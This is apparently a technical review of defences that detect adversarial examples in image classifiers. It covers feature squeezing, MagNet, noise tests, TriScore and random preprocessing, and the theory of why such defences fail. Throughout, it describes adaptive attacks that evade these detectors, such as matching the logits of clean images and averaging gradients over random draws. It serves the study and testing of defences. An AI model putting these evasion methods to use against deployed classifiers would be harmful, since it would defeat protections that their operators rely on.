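In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked feature squeezing before either technique was available, to test whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They drew 100 test images from each dataset, kept those that the network classified correctly, and looked for the smallest L2 change needed for the attack to succeed, with no limit on its size. To get around the rounding, they searched on a version of the network without it and kept any image that also fooled the network with rounding.

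The table gives the average L2 change for each defence, and the search succeeded on every image against all of them. For a single squeezer, success meant that the classifier got the squeezed image wrong. For the combined detector, the image also had to stay below the detector's L1 threshold of 0.3076.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Colour reduction (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
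| Median smoothing, two by two | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both, with the detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Median smoothing was the best single squeezer against nearly all static attacks on CIFAR-10, but an attacker who knew about it needed no larger change to beat it. On MNIST, smoothing with a five-by-five window even made the attack easier, with an average change of 0.61, probably because such heavy blurring makes the classifier less sure of the digit.

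Colour reduction forced the attacker to make larger changes. On MNIST, an L2 change of 4.76 is as large as turning about 23 pixels from black to white, which a person would see. On CIFAR-10, a change of 0.601 amounts to shifting every colour value by fewer than 3 levels out of 255, which hardly anyone would notice. The attacked CIFAR-10 images also had a lower average L1 score than the clean ones (0.168 against 0.225), so a stricter threshold would probably not have helped much.

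On CIFAR-10, the attack used a larger change to beat colour reduction alone (0.945) than to pass the whole detector (0.601). An image that passes the whole detector will usually beat colour reduction too, so the search against colour reduction alone must have missed some smaller changes. All the figures in the table are upper limits on the change an attacker needs.

### The reply, and the random cutoff

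Xu and colleagues responded by running the same attack code on their own MNIST detector. Its threshold was 0.0029, about a hundred times stricter than the one He and colleagues had attacked. They did not repeat the test on CIFAR-10 because they had no version of the non-local means filter that worked with the attack code.

They also tried to make the detector unpredictable by randomising the cutoff at which the 1-bit squeezer rounds pixels up or down. The cutoff was drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625, instead of being fixed at 0.5. They then tested an attacker who anticipates this and searches for an image that passes at all three cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The table gives the attacker's success rates.

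| Attacker's goal | Fixed cutoff, unlimited change | Fixed cutoff, budget of 0.3 | Random cutoff, unlimited change | Random cutoff, anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 68% | 1% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| Next class in the list | 44% | 0% | 16.2% | 34.5% |
| Least likely class | 24% | 0% | 7.6% | 28.5% |

Xu and colleagues rightly argue that an attack's success means little when the attacker can change the image without limit. The largest change to any pixel averaged 0.79 to 0.89 in the successful adversarial images, many of which no longer looked like the original digit.

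But the same column shows that the search was poor. An attacker with no limit could submit a clean image of a different digit, which the classifier would read as that digit and the detector would accept about 96% of the time. Success should therefore be close to 96% for all three goals, and most of the gap between that and 24% comes from the search program.

For the results at a budget of 0.3, Xu and colleagues clipped the changes from this same search to 0.3 rather than running an attack designed for that limit. A search that minimizes L2 can make large changes to a few pixels, and clipping reduces those the most. Changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.3 gives an L2 change of 8.4, three times the average of 2.80 in the successful untargeted examples, so an attack designed for the limit could have made much larger changes overall.

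At least on MNIST, there is a better reason to believe the result, one that doesn't depend on anyone's search. A change of 0.3 cannot move a nearly black or nearly white pixel across the cutoff, so the attacker can affect the 1-bit copy only through the grey pixels at the edges of the strokes. The copy of a mostly black-and-white digit therefore looks almost the same as before, and the classifier will usually still read it correctly. If the attacker fools the classifier on the full-depth image, the two predictions disagree and the detector raises an alarm. This argument doesn't apply to photographs, because at 5 bits a change of about 0.016 is enough to push any pixel past a rounding point.

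The random cutoff reduced the attacker's success by roughly two thirds or more, but an attacker who anticipated it recovered much of the loss. For the least likely class, success was higher than against the fixed cutoff, which is another sign that the original search was weak. The attacker had to make larger changes to the images. In the untargeted attack, the average L2 change rose from 2.80 to 3.63, and many of the images became unrecognisable. However, preparing for only three cutoffs is a modest effort compared with averaging over 40 draws.

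### Stronger versions of standard attacks

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, showed that an attacker can evade the detector without knowing about it. They ran ordinary attacks on 100 images from each dataset, using the networks and thresholds of Xu and colleagues, and increased only the strength of the attacks. They strengthened the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack by requiring a larger logit margin for the wrong class. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10.

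| Required logit margin | Success, any wrong class | Success, next class | Success, least likely class | Average largest pixel change, any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0.033 |
| 30 | 78% | 51% | 6% | 0.073 |
| 50 | 96% | 98% | 94% | 0.130 |
| 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.243 |

Xu and colleagues had tested only targeted versions of this attack, with a margin of 10. Their 100% detection rate for it on CIFAR-10 was therefore accurate but depended heavily on the margin. At this margin, a third of the untargeted examples evaded detection, but none of the targeted ones did. That fits the suspicion that untargeted attacks are harder to undo, although median smoothing alone had shown no such difference in Xu and colleagues' companion note.

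BIM improved in the same way. Xu and colleagues detected 55% of its successful CIFAR-10 examples at a budget of 0.008, but when Sharma and Chen used a budget of 0.07, or about 18 levels out of 255, every image fooled the classifier and passed the detector. They describe this distortion as minimal, but it is more than twice the common limit of 8/255. They report only the lowest budget that gave the highest success rate, so we can't tell from their test how many images would pass at 8/255. Mumcu and Yilmaz's detection results at that limit were often worse than chance, which suggests that on many networks most images would pass.

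The MNIST results are less convincing. BIM needed a budget of 0.9, and Sharma and Chen concede that the distortion was clear. They also used EAD, a relative of the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack that also penalizes the sum of the pixel changes and so tends to alter fewer pixels. With a margin of 30, EAD succeeded on 93% to 97% of images. The digits remain readable, but the largest change to a pixel averaged more than 0.95, close to the full range from black to white. These results therefore don't contradict the claim that feature squeezing withstands attacks on MNIST at a budget of 0.3.

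### MagNet and ten other detectors

Meng and Chen tested MagNet on MNIST with Carlini-Wagner examples made by an attacker who did not know about the defence. MagNet flagged or correctly classified more than 99% of the examples at every confidence setting from 0 to 40. Unlike feature squeezing, it remained effective when the attacker raised the confidence setting to get a larger margin.

In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated MagNet with what they describe as only a slight increase in distortion. Their attacker knew that MagNet relied on autoencoders but not their exact parameters, and made examples that transferred to MagNet's autoencoders. The attack therefore worked despite the secrecy of the parameters, which Meng and Chen had hoped would protect the system. An attacker who had the parameters would find the task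 even easier. Xu and colleagues point out that gradients pass through the whole of MagNet, so it lacks even the obstacle that rounding provides.

*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that MagNet also fails against attackers who know nothing about it if they limit the sum of the pixel changes instead of the L2 size. Meng and Chen's original result against such attackers therefore held for the attacks they had tried, but not in general.

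Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection schemes from seven papers in the same way. They broke all ten by choosing a suitable objective for each, and many failed even when the attacker ignored the detector. They concluded that the properties people had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples are not. The fragility premise is a belief of this kind, since it generalises from the examples that existing attack programs produce to every example an attacker could produce.

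He et al. found that an attacker could evade three detectors at once by changing the input only a little more. Two of the detectors were trained networks, and the third used the density of the features in the last hidden layer. An alarm from any of them counted as a detection. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 change needed to fool the classifier rose from 0.11 without a detector to 0.18 with all three. One reason is that examples made to evade one detector often evade another. Those made to evade one of the trained networks also evaded the density-based detector 96% of the time, although examples made to evade the density-based detector evaded that network only 21% of the time.

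### Imitating a clean image under noise

The noise test of Roth and colleagues is harder to evade than a comparison of labels, because it measures how far the predicted class's lead in the logits shrinks under noise. Tramèr and colleagues explain why it detects both of the usual kinds of attack. PGD produces an abnormally large lead, which noise can shrink a lot without changing the label. An attack that seeks the smallest change to the input produces a tiny lead, which noise erases, putting the true class ahead.

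Roth and colleagues considered an attacker whose examples also fool the classifier under noise, but these examples still tend to have an abnormally large lead. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, compared that attack with one that imitates clean images. The second attacker measured the average logits of clean images in the target class, with and without noise, and looked for an altered image whose logits matched both. They used CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 and 256 noisy copies per image. The table gives the detection rates at one of the four noise strengths they tried.

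| Attack | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the detector | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| Also fools the classifier under noise | 3.6% | 48.8% |
| Imitates the logits of clean images | 0.3% | 2.2% |

At the strongest noise setting, the detector caught none of the imitations, though it still caught 88.2% of the examples that fooled the classifier under noise, at a false positive rate of 5%. A defender who had tested it only on the latter might reasonably have thought it was robust.

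Hosseini and colleagues then let the defender adapt by training a small network to recognise the imitations from their logits. It caught 62.7% of them at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 1.7% when the attacker also took this network into account. They then spent 25 rounds alternately attacking and retraining the network. The final version caught 83.1% of the original imitations but only 2.9% of new examples made against it. The detector flagged images from these adapted attacks less often than clean ones.

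Tramèr and colleagues independently reached the same result, also at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Roth and colleagues had reported detecting 71.4% of attacks in that setting. Attacks that matched the logits of a single clean image from another class reduced detection to 17%. A version of the detector with ten kinds of noise caught only 10%, because the defender has to loosen each threshold to keep the overall false positive rate fixed. When the attacker also averaged over the noise, detection fell to 0%, and every example still fooled the classifier.

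### The detector with two criteria

The detector by Yu and colleagues checks how stable an input is under noise and how many steps an attack needs to change its label. It relies on the idea that an adversarial example cannot easily be both stable under noise and close to a decision boundary.

Tramèr and colleagues found that an adversarial example can meet both criteria. They started from a confident adversarial example and moved back towards the original image, and they often found a point along the way that met both. In hindsight this isn't very surprising, since the detector relies on natural images having both properties. Within the limits Yu and colleagues had set on the attacker, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the attacked images.

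Yu and colleagues had tested their defence with an adaptive attack, which mostly failed. The attack tried to satisfy four objectives at once, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could improve all four together. The code also left out a standard step of PGD that keeps the size of each move constant. At a budget of 0.1, two versions of the attack succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time, which hinted at the omission because their success rates normally differ by only a few percentage points. The detector used the same code to count attack steps, so the omission may have weakened both the defence and the test.

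Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, including this detector. Nearly all the original papers included an adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues found a better one in every case. Twelve of the thirteen original teams confirmed the new results.

### TriScore's own test

The problem persists. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals from an existing classifier: how unusual the logits are, an estimate of how close the image is to a class boundary, and a reclassification test that compares the image's class probabilities with those for a mirrored copy and a slightly cropped one. Against ten static attacks on ImageNet, TriScore had a higher average AUROC than 15 other detectors on all four networks tested, but its averages were only between 0.62 and 0.72.

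Gursoy and Mansard then attacked their own detector, using 2,000 images per network and a budget of 4/255. They set the threshold for a false positive rate of 5% and tried several weights for the detector's score. The table gives the share of images that the network misclassified and the detector passed.

| Network | Attack ignores the detector | Best weight | Weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 26.2% |
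| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 17.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% | 24.7% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% | 31.0% |

Among images that the network had classified correctly before the attack, the attack's success rate at the best weight ranged from 85% on ViT-B/16 to 99% on Swin-T. Swin-T had looked the safest of the four networks when the attack ignored the detector, so the static test did not show which network would be hardest for an informed attacker. Gursoy and Mansard also passed the same altered images to five simpler detectors that the attack had not targeted, and the images evaded them at least 99% of the time.

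Only one of the three signals compares predictions on modified copies, so the result doesn't show how weak that comparison is on its own. But TriScore gives the most weight to whichever signal is most unusual, so an image with a low total probably looked ordinary on all three. An adversarial image can look ordinary even if its label sometimes changes, because clean images also changed label under the mirror or the crop between 3% and 14% of the time, depending on the network.

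### Whether detection raises the attacker's cost

Xu and colleagues accept that adaptive attacks can beat feature squeezing, but argue that the defence makes the attacker's task considerably harder. One difficulty is the extra computing time. The adaptive attack took about 20 seconds per MNIST image, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. However, an attacker who needs one image can easily wait 20 seconds.

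The attacker may also have to change the image more, which is a more serious obstacle. In the tests by He and colleagues, the combined detector roughly tripled the L2 change on both datasets. This matters if it makes the change visible, as on MNIST, or if the attacker has a very tight perturbation budget. Kalita and Singh analyse the same conflict as a trade-off between fooling the model and staying stable. At the usual budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, however, attackers could do both against TriScore and the noise test. A limit on faint changes does not constrain an attacker who uses a visible sticker.

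The argument that detection makes attacks harder is strongest for attackers who have no copy of the system and must try their images on the real one. Each failed attempt may raise an alarm, as some did against feature squeezing. Randomness also helps, because the attacker can't be sure beforehand that an image will pass. In the untargeted test by Xu and colleagues, the random cutoff reduced success from 68% to 17%, so about a quarter as many examples got through. If each submission of a prepared image had an independent one-in-four chance of passing, the attacker could expect about three alarms before succeeding. This would help a service that suspends an account after one alarm, but would do very little for one that only rejects the image and lets the user try again.

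Most adaptive tests don't measure how many alarms an outsider would set off while looking for an undetectable adversarial example, because they give the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector. Full access is a sensible assumption for testing whether such examples exist. The attacks on MagNet are a reason not to expect many alarms, since the attackers needed only a rough idea of how it worked and could prepare their examples on autoencoders of their own.

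### What a failed adaptive attack proves

An adaptive attack may fail only because the search was poor, as the TriScore results show. Gursoy and Mansard's attack worked on 97.2% of images on RegNet with a weight of 0.25, but on only 17.6% with a weight of 2, well below the 44.7% for an attack that ignored the detector. If they had tried only a weight of 2, they would have had good grounds for calling TriScore robust.

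An attack's search method matters as much as its settings. He and colleagues tried two ways of attacking 1-bit colour reduction on MNIST. Both succeeded on every image, but one needed an average L2 change of 3.86 and the other 7.49. Using only the second would have made the defence look almost twice as strong. Tramèr and colleagues give a more extreme case, a network deliberately designed to have useless gradients. When combined with training on adversarial examples, it had a reported accuracy of 50% under attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. An attack that averaged the gradient over thousands of nearby points reduced this to 0.16%.

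Automated tools such as AutoAttack don't remove the problem. AutoAttack had already been run on four of the thirteen defences, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to many detectors. Tramèr and colleagues add that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it, so surviving the attacks that broke earlier defences is only a basic check.

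A useful way to check a failed attack is to remove the limit on how much the attacker can change the input and see whether success rises to nearly 100%, as it must if the search works. The attack in the reply by Xu and colleagues fails this test. Tramèr and colleagues also check whether more steps and fresh starting points improve an attack. One of the thirteen defences they studied used a detector for each class, trained on adversarial examples. With changes limited to 8/255, their best attacks reduced the accuracy of its two versions to 11% and 37%. They thought these figures were close to the truth because the defence was simple, its gradients appeared usable, and doubling the number of steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They still call this an empirical estimate because they have no proof that a better attack doesn't exist.

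## Theory of when a changed prediction carries information

Feature squeezing caught most of the examples made by static attackers, but adaptive attackers evaded it with changes that were still hard to see in photographs. Both kinds of example fool the same classifier, and they differ mainly in where they lie relative to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score.

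### How far an attack goes past the boundary

Suppose the boundary is flat and an attacker moves an image straight towards it. The image reaches the boundary after a distance D₀, and the attacker stops at a distance D. A squeezer then removes a share q of the attacker's change and leaves everything else alone. The original label returns if

(1 − q)D < D₀

If the boundary is 0.20 away and the attack stops at 0.21, the squeezer can restore the original prediction by removing 5% of the change. If the attack continues to 0.40, the squeezer has to remove more than half.

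This simple model fits the three untargeted attacks that Xu and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10. DeepFool's average L2 change of 0.235 is a rough estimate of the distance to the nearest boundary. BIM's average change was 0.368, so a squeezer might have to remove up to 36% of it. FGSM's was 0.863, so a squeezer might have to remove up to 73%. The detection rates fell in the same order, from 77% for DeepFool to 55% for BIM and 21% for FGSM.

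The L-infinity Carlini-Wagner attack fits the theory less well, because it was easier to detect than BIM despite making larger changes. It targeted particular classes, whose boundaries are usually further away, and its changes may also have been easier to remove. The share q depends on the pattern of the change as well as on the squeezer. An adaptive attacker can therefore go further past the boundary or choose a change that the squeezer mostly leaves in place.

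Yu and colleagues tracked this process on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, measuring how far Gaussian noise moved the predicted probabilities as the attack went on. When the attacker sought only a wrong label, this distance separated the attacked images from clean ones perfectly. When the attacker also tried to reduce the distance, the attacked images' distances began to overlap with those of clean images after about 100 steps and later fell below them. Meanwhile, the attacked images moved deeper into the wrong class. By step 400, moving them to another class took many more attack steps than moving clean images did.

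### Why random noise rarely restores the label

A squeezer can remove part of the attacker's pattern, whereas random noise moves the image back across the decision boundary only by chance. In an image with d pixel values, typically only about 1/√d of the noise's length lies in the direction perpendicular to a given flat boundary, so the noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that factor is about 388.

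Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this for flat boundaries and extended it to boundaries with little curvature. They also considered an attacker who searches for the smallest successful change using only m randomly chosen directions. That change is about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest one without the restriction. An attacker limited to 1% of the directions therefore needs a change only about ten times as large.

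They checked this on four networks, with m between a hundredth and a quarter of d. The measured changes averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted size. The evidence is weaker for purely random noise, where m is 1, because the theorem then requires a much flatter boundary. Their curvature estimates met the requirement when m was a thousandth of d, or about 150 directions for a large photograph.

The result also gives a simple estimate of when noise will expose an attack. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel moves the image about 0.01 towards or away from the boundary, whatever the number of pixels. DeepFool overshoots the boundary by 2%, which is about 0.005 for an average CIFAR-10 image. If the boundary is flat, the noise has about a one-in-three chance of moving that image back across the boundary. For an image 0.1 past the boundary, the chance is practically zero.

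Noise returns an adversarial image to its correct class only half the time, even when the image lies exactly on a flat boundary. It can do so more often if the wrong class occupies a thin pocket surrounded by the correct one, which is how Yu and colleagues picture an attack that has only just succeeded.

The same geometry suggests why smoothing may not hinder an adaptive attacker much. Averaging an image over two-by-two pixel blocks leaves the attacker a quarter of the directions in which to change it. If those directions were random, the attacker would need to double the change. This is a rough estimate because the directions aren't random, since classifiers may respond more strongly to smooth patterns than to pixel-level ones, and because median smoothing is not quite an average. When He and colleagues attacked median smoothing on CIFAR-10, they did not need a larger change.

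### Features that people do not notice

A change can be too faint to see without being fragile, though the fragility premise is appealing largely because people assume otherwise. For example, if every CIFAR-10-sized image in one class had an average brightness of 0.495 and every image in another had an average of 0.505, a classifier could separate the two classes perfectly by average brightness. An attacker could then change the class of a darker image by brightening every pixel by 0.01, which nobody would notice.

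Blurring, mirroring or slightly shifting the attacked image would leave its average brightness almost unchanged. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel would also have little effect, moving the average over 3,072 values by only about 0.002. The attack, though invisible, would therefore be stable under all of these modifications.

Real classifiers also use patterns that people overlook. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any number f(x) computed from an input. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

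E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails this requirement is called non-robust. Average brightness in the invented example is non-robust even though blur doesn't affect it, because the definition concerns the worst change an attacker could make. A squeezer instead makes a fixed change that isn't chosen to reverse the feature.

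To show that ordinary datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that wrong class. A picture that looked like a dog might be labelled "cat", with only the faint adversarial change connecting it to cats. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

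| How they chose the new labels | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 95.3% |
| Random class for each image | 63.3% |
| Fixed new class for each original class | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. With random labels, a little of the accuracy could come from visible features that the attack had strengthened. When each class is instead relabeled as a fixed other class, the visible features point to the wrong answer on the test images, so the 43.7% accuracy is particularly strong evidence that the faint changes carried information about the classes.

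The experiment doesn't prove that every adversarial example uses such features. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples constructed by Nakkiran that don't, and a network can't learn the classes from those examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which challenges their account, describes non-robust features as noise-like and meaningless to people. A detector's success depends less on what these features mean than on whether a squeezer can remove them without changing predictions on clean inputs.

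*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that are independent artefacts of a dataset from small patterns entangled with robust features. A squeezer that destroys entangled patterns probably also removes evidence that the classifier uses on clean images. The classifier may still give a clean image the same label if the robust features are strong enough on their own, which is the favourable case for the defence.

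Different networks tend to learn similar non-robust features, which could explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the relabelled images, and those that learned the most from them were also fooled most often by examples made for the original network. Attacks that exploit widely shared features may depend less on being finely tuned to one network. This would fit Mumcu and Yilmaz's tests, in which detection of some transferable attacks was worse than chance.

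### How large a shift a label change needs

A defender can also reason about the logits, which are much easier to measure than distances between images. Kalita and Singh derive a limit on when a modification can change the label, and it holds for any classifier and any modification.

Let ŷ be the original predicted class, z_j the original logit of class j, and Δ_j the change in that logit caused by the modification.

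1. For some other class j to win or tie, z_j + Δ_j must be at least z_ŷ + Δ_ŷ. Rearranging gives Δ_j − Δ_ŷ ≥ z_ŷ − z_j.
2. The right-hand side is at least the logit margin γ, since γ is the gap between the top class and its closest rival. So γ ≤ Δ_j − Δ_ŷ ≤ |Δ_j| + |Δ_ŷ|.
3. The sum of two absolute values is at most √2 times the square root of their summed squares. Including the changes to all the other logits can only increase that root, which gives the L2 size of the whole shift, ‖Δ‖.

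The result is

γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

If an image has a margin of 4 and a modification shifts its logits by 2, the right-hand side is about 2.83. This is less than 4, so the label cannot change. The smallest shift that could produce a tie is also about 2.83, and it would lower the top logit by 2 and raise the runner-up by 2. A cruder bound that lets each of the two logits move by the full 2 would be 4, which would not rule out a tie.

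A shift above the limit makes a label change possible but not certain. For example, raising all ten logits by 5 is a shift of about 15.8, but it doesn't change any prediction.

Under this limit, a modification has to shift the logits much further to change the label of a typical PGD example than to change that of a DeepFool example. An adaptive attacker can avoid a label change by increasing the margin, reducing the shift, or making the shift affect both classes equally.

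Kalita and Singh also turn the inequality into a guarantee that needs no modified copies at run time. The operator computes √2 times the largest shift for each image in an unlabelled sample and sets a cutoff that about 95% of these values fall below. A new image is certified as stable if its margin exceeds the cutoff. The chance that an image is certified and its label still changes is at most 5%.

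Over 84 runs, this rule certified 23% of clean images, and about 0.02% of all images received a certificate and then changed label. The classifier was correct on 98.9% of certified images and 82.6% of the rest. However, the guarantee assumes that new images resemble the sample. Attackers choose their images, and PGD is designed to produce large margins, so a defender could not safely use the certificate to skip the check for attacks.

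### When the copies add nothing

The inequality suggests that label changes may add little information beyond the margin. Kalita and Singh make this precise for detecting a classifier's ordinary mistakes. Suppose two images have identical logits, but only one is classified correctly. If blurring tends to move both images' logits in the same way, the blurred prediction gives a defender no information about which image is misclassified.

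In technical terms, if the shifts are independent of correctness given the original logits, then

P(correct | logits, label changes, confidence changes) = P(correct | logits)

A score that uses both consistency and the logits then cannot have a higher AUROC than the best score based on the logits alone. A consistency score could still have a higher AUROC than a poor score based on the logits.

To test this, Kalita and Singh made six copies of each image:

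- a rotation of two degrees
- an increase of 10% in brightness
- an increase of 10% in contrast
- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01
- a mild blur over three by three pixels
- JPEG compression at quality 75

To check that these changes were harmless, they used a vision-language model to classify 360 modified images and 60 clean ones. It assigned all 420 to their original classes.

Their consistency score averages two quantities. S is the share of copies that keep the original label, and D is the average change in the highest class probability:

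C = ½S + ½(1 − D)

If five of six copies keep the label and the top probability changes by 0.10 on average, the score is about 0.87. A low score marks the prediction as doubtful.

The full study consisted of 201 evaluations on four datasets, three of ordinary photographs and one of retinal scans. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing correct from incorrect predictions on clean images.

| Networks | Confidence | Logit margin | Consistency |
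|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks with a new final layer | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 |
| Transformers with a new final layer | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 |
| A mixed group of 13 networks | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 |

Consistency did worse than confidence in every group. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, the share of copies that kept the label had an AUROC of 0.508, about the same as guessing, while the margin scored 0.773.

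A more direct test compared images with similar margins. If consistency contained information beyond the margin, misclassified images in each group should have shifted further than correctly classified ones. The AUROC averaged only 0.515 and was above 0.5 in fewer than half of the 84 runs. The theorem fixes all the logits, while this test fixes only the margin, and only roughly, but the two conditions are close enough to make redundancy a convincing explanation.

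### When confidence is misleading

The argument for redundancy fails if something has corrupted the original logits. Two images may then have the same logits even though one prediction depends on the image's content and the other on noise. Blurring should change the prediction that depends on noise more.

Kalita and Singh found this pattern on a standard set of damaged CIFAR-10 images. For four kinds of noise, the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Using the blurred copy alone gave an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. The consistency score helped most where the classifiers were most overconfident. On images damaged by blur, it did slightly worse than the margin.

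The benefit transferred poorly to unfamiliar damage. When a model learned to combine consistency with confidence using examples of every kind of damage except noise, consistency improved its AUROC on noisy images by only 0.002, compared with 0.067 when the examples included other kinds of noise. An operator may need labelled examples of roughly the right kind of damage to learn how much weight to give consistency.

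PGD is a more extreme case because it pushes the classifier towards a confident mistake. Before running this test, Kalita and Singh predicted that consistency would detect attacks better than confidence. They attacked 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using 500 images per run and ten PGD steps. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing attacked images from clean ones.

| Score | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
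|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Low consistency, all six changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Low consistency, noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Shift in internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The prediction held in every run at every budget. But the comparison with confidence is less favourable to consistency than it looks, because a rule that flagged unusually high confidence would have had an AUROC of 0.895 at 4/255 and 0.977 at 8/255. Consistency would have beaten that rule only at the smallest budget, with 0.83 against 0.63. However, a defender could safely reverse the confidence rule only if they knew which kind of attack to expect, as with feature squeezing's below-chance scores.

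At 4/255 and 8/255, the row for noise shows that attacked images were usually more stable than clean ones, which fits the geometry of images deep inside the wrong class. Most of the detection must have come from the other five changes, probably because some of them disrupt the attacker's pattern instead of moving the image in a random direction.

### An attack that penalises instability

Kalita and Singh also tested an attacker who wants the wrong prediction to remain stable. The attacker tries to maximize

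error on the true class − λ × instability of the copies

The instability term measures how poorly the copies support the image's current predicted class and how much their confidence differs. The weight λ determines how much stability matters. This attack was run for 20 steps on four of the networks.

| Budget | Weight λ | Attacks that changed the prediction | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
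| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With a moderate weight at 4/255, the attacker still fooled the classifier 70% of the time, and detection became noticeably worse. With a heavy weight, detection fell far below chance, but the attack rarely worked. Kalita and Singh read this as a trade-off in which the attacker can fool the model or keep the prediction stable, but rarely both.

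The AUROC of 0.09 covers all the attacked images, including the 94% whose predictions the attack failed to change. Most of these were still classified correctly and had become very stable, so there was no mistake to detect. Within the attacked set, the consistency score ranked wrong predictions as less stable than correct ones with an AUROC of 0.86, so the few images that did fool the classifier were among the easier ones to detect.

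The trade-off may also come partly from how the attack combines its aims. At the start, the classifier still predicts the true class, so the instability term rewards copies that support that class more strongly. Because the copies closely resemble the image, the objective is roughly (1 − λ) times the error on the true class. The two aims would therefore roughly cancel at λ = 1, while at λ = 5 the attacker would begin by strengthening the correct prediction.

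An attacker could avoid this problem by choosing a wrong class in advance and pushing both the image and its copies towards it. An attacker therefore probably has to sacrifice less for stability than the heavy penalty suggests. The adaptive attack on TriScore achieved both aims on nearly every image with a light weight, and did much worse with a heavy one.

Kalita and Singh acknowledge that stronger or differently weighted attacks might break the trade-off, and they don't claim that their score is robust. Their adaptive test used four small CIFAR-10 networks and one objective with three weights. The inequality itself doesn't prevent an attacker from finding a wrong prediction that has a large margin and stays the same on every copy.

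### The limits of random preprocessing

If an attacker can prepare for fixed modifications, a defender might try random ones. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) chooses from 25 transformations and applies them in random order. According to *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), its designers claimed an accuracy under attack 24 times better than that of a network trained on adversarial examples. An attack broke BaRT about three years later.

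Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that most earlier defences of this kind had too little randomness to need a special attack. They attacked five defences that other researchers had broken by averaging the gradient over many random draws, but used only one draw per step. The attack still succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. Against one of the five, the noise test of Roth and colleagues, 4,000 steps with one draw each worked almost as well as 100 steps with 40 draws each, because taking many small steps also averages out the randomness.

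Stronger randomness also makes the classifier less accurate on clean images, so the defender usually retrains it on randomly modified ones. This trains the classifier to give the same answer whatever the modification, which makes the wrong answer the attacker caused more stable too.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a single number x in place of an image. x has a mean of −1 in one class and +1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and the classifier predicts the class from the sign of x. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1. The table shows the results of their formulas for an attacker who can move x by 0.5 and a defence whose random number also has a standard deviation of 1.

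| Version | Correct without an attack | Share of those still correct under attack | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Adjusted, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The random shift lowers the total number of correct answers under attack, as the last column shows. It looks protective on the measure in the third column, which Gao and colleagues use, because the defence makes more mistakes on clean inputs and those inputs no longer count as ones the attacker can spoil. Adjusting the classifier and taking a majority vote recover the accuracy but remove the apparent protection.

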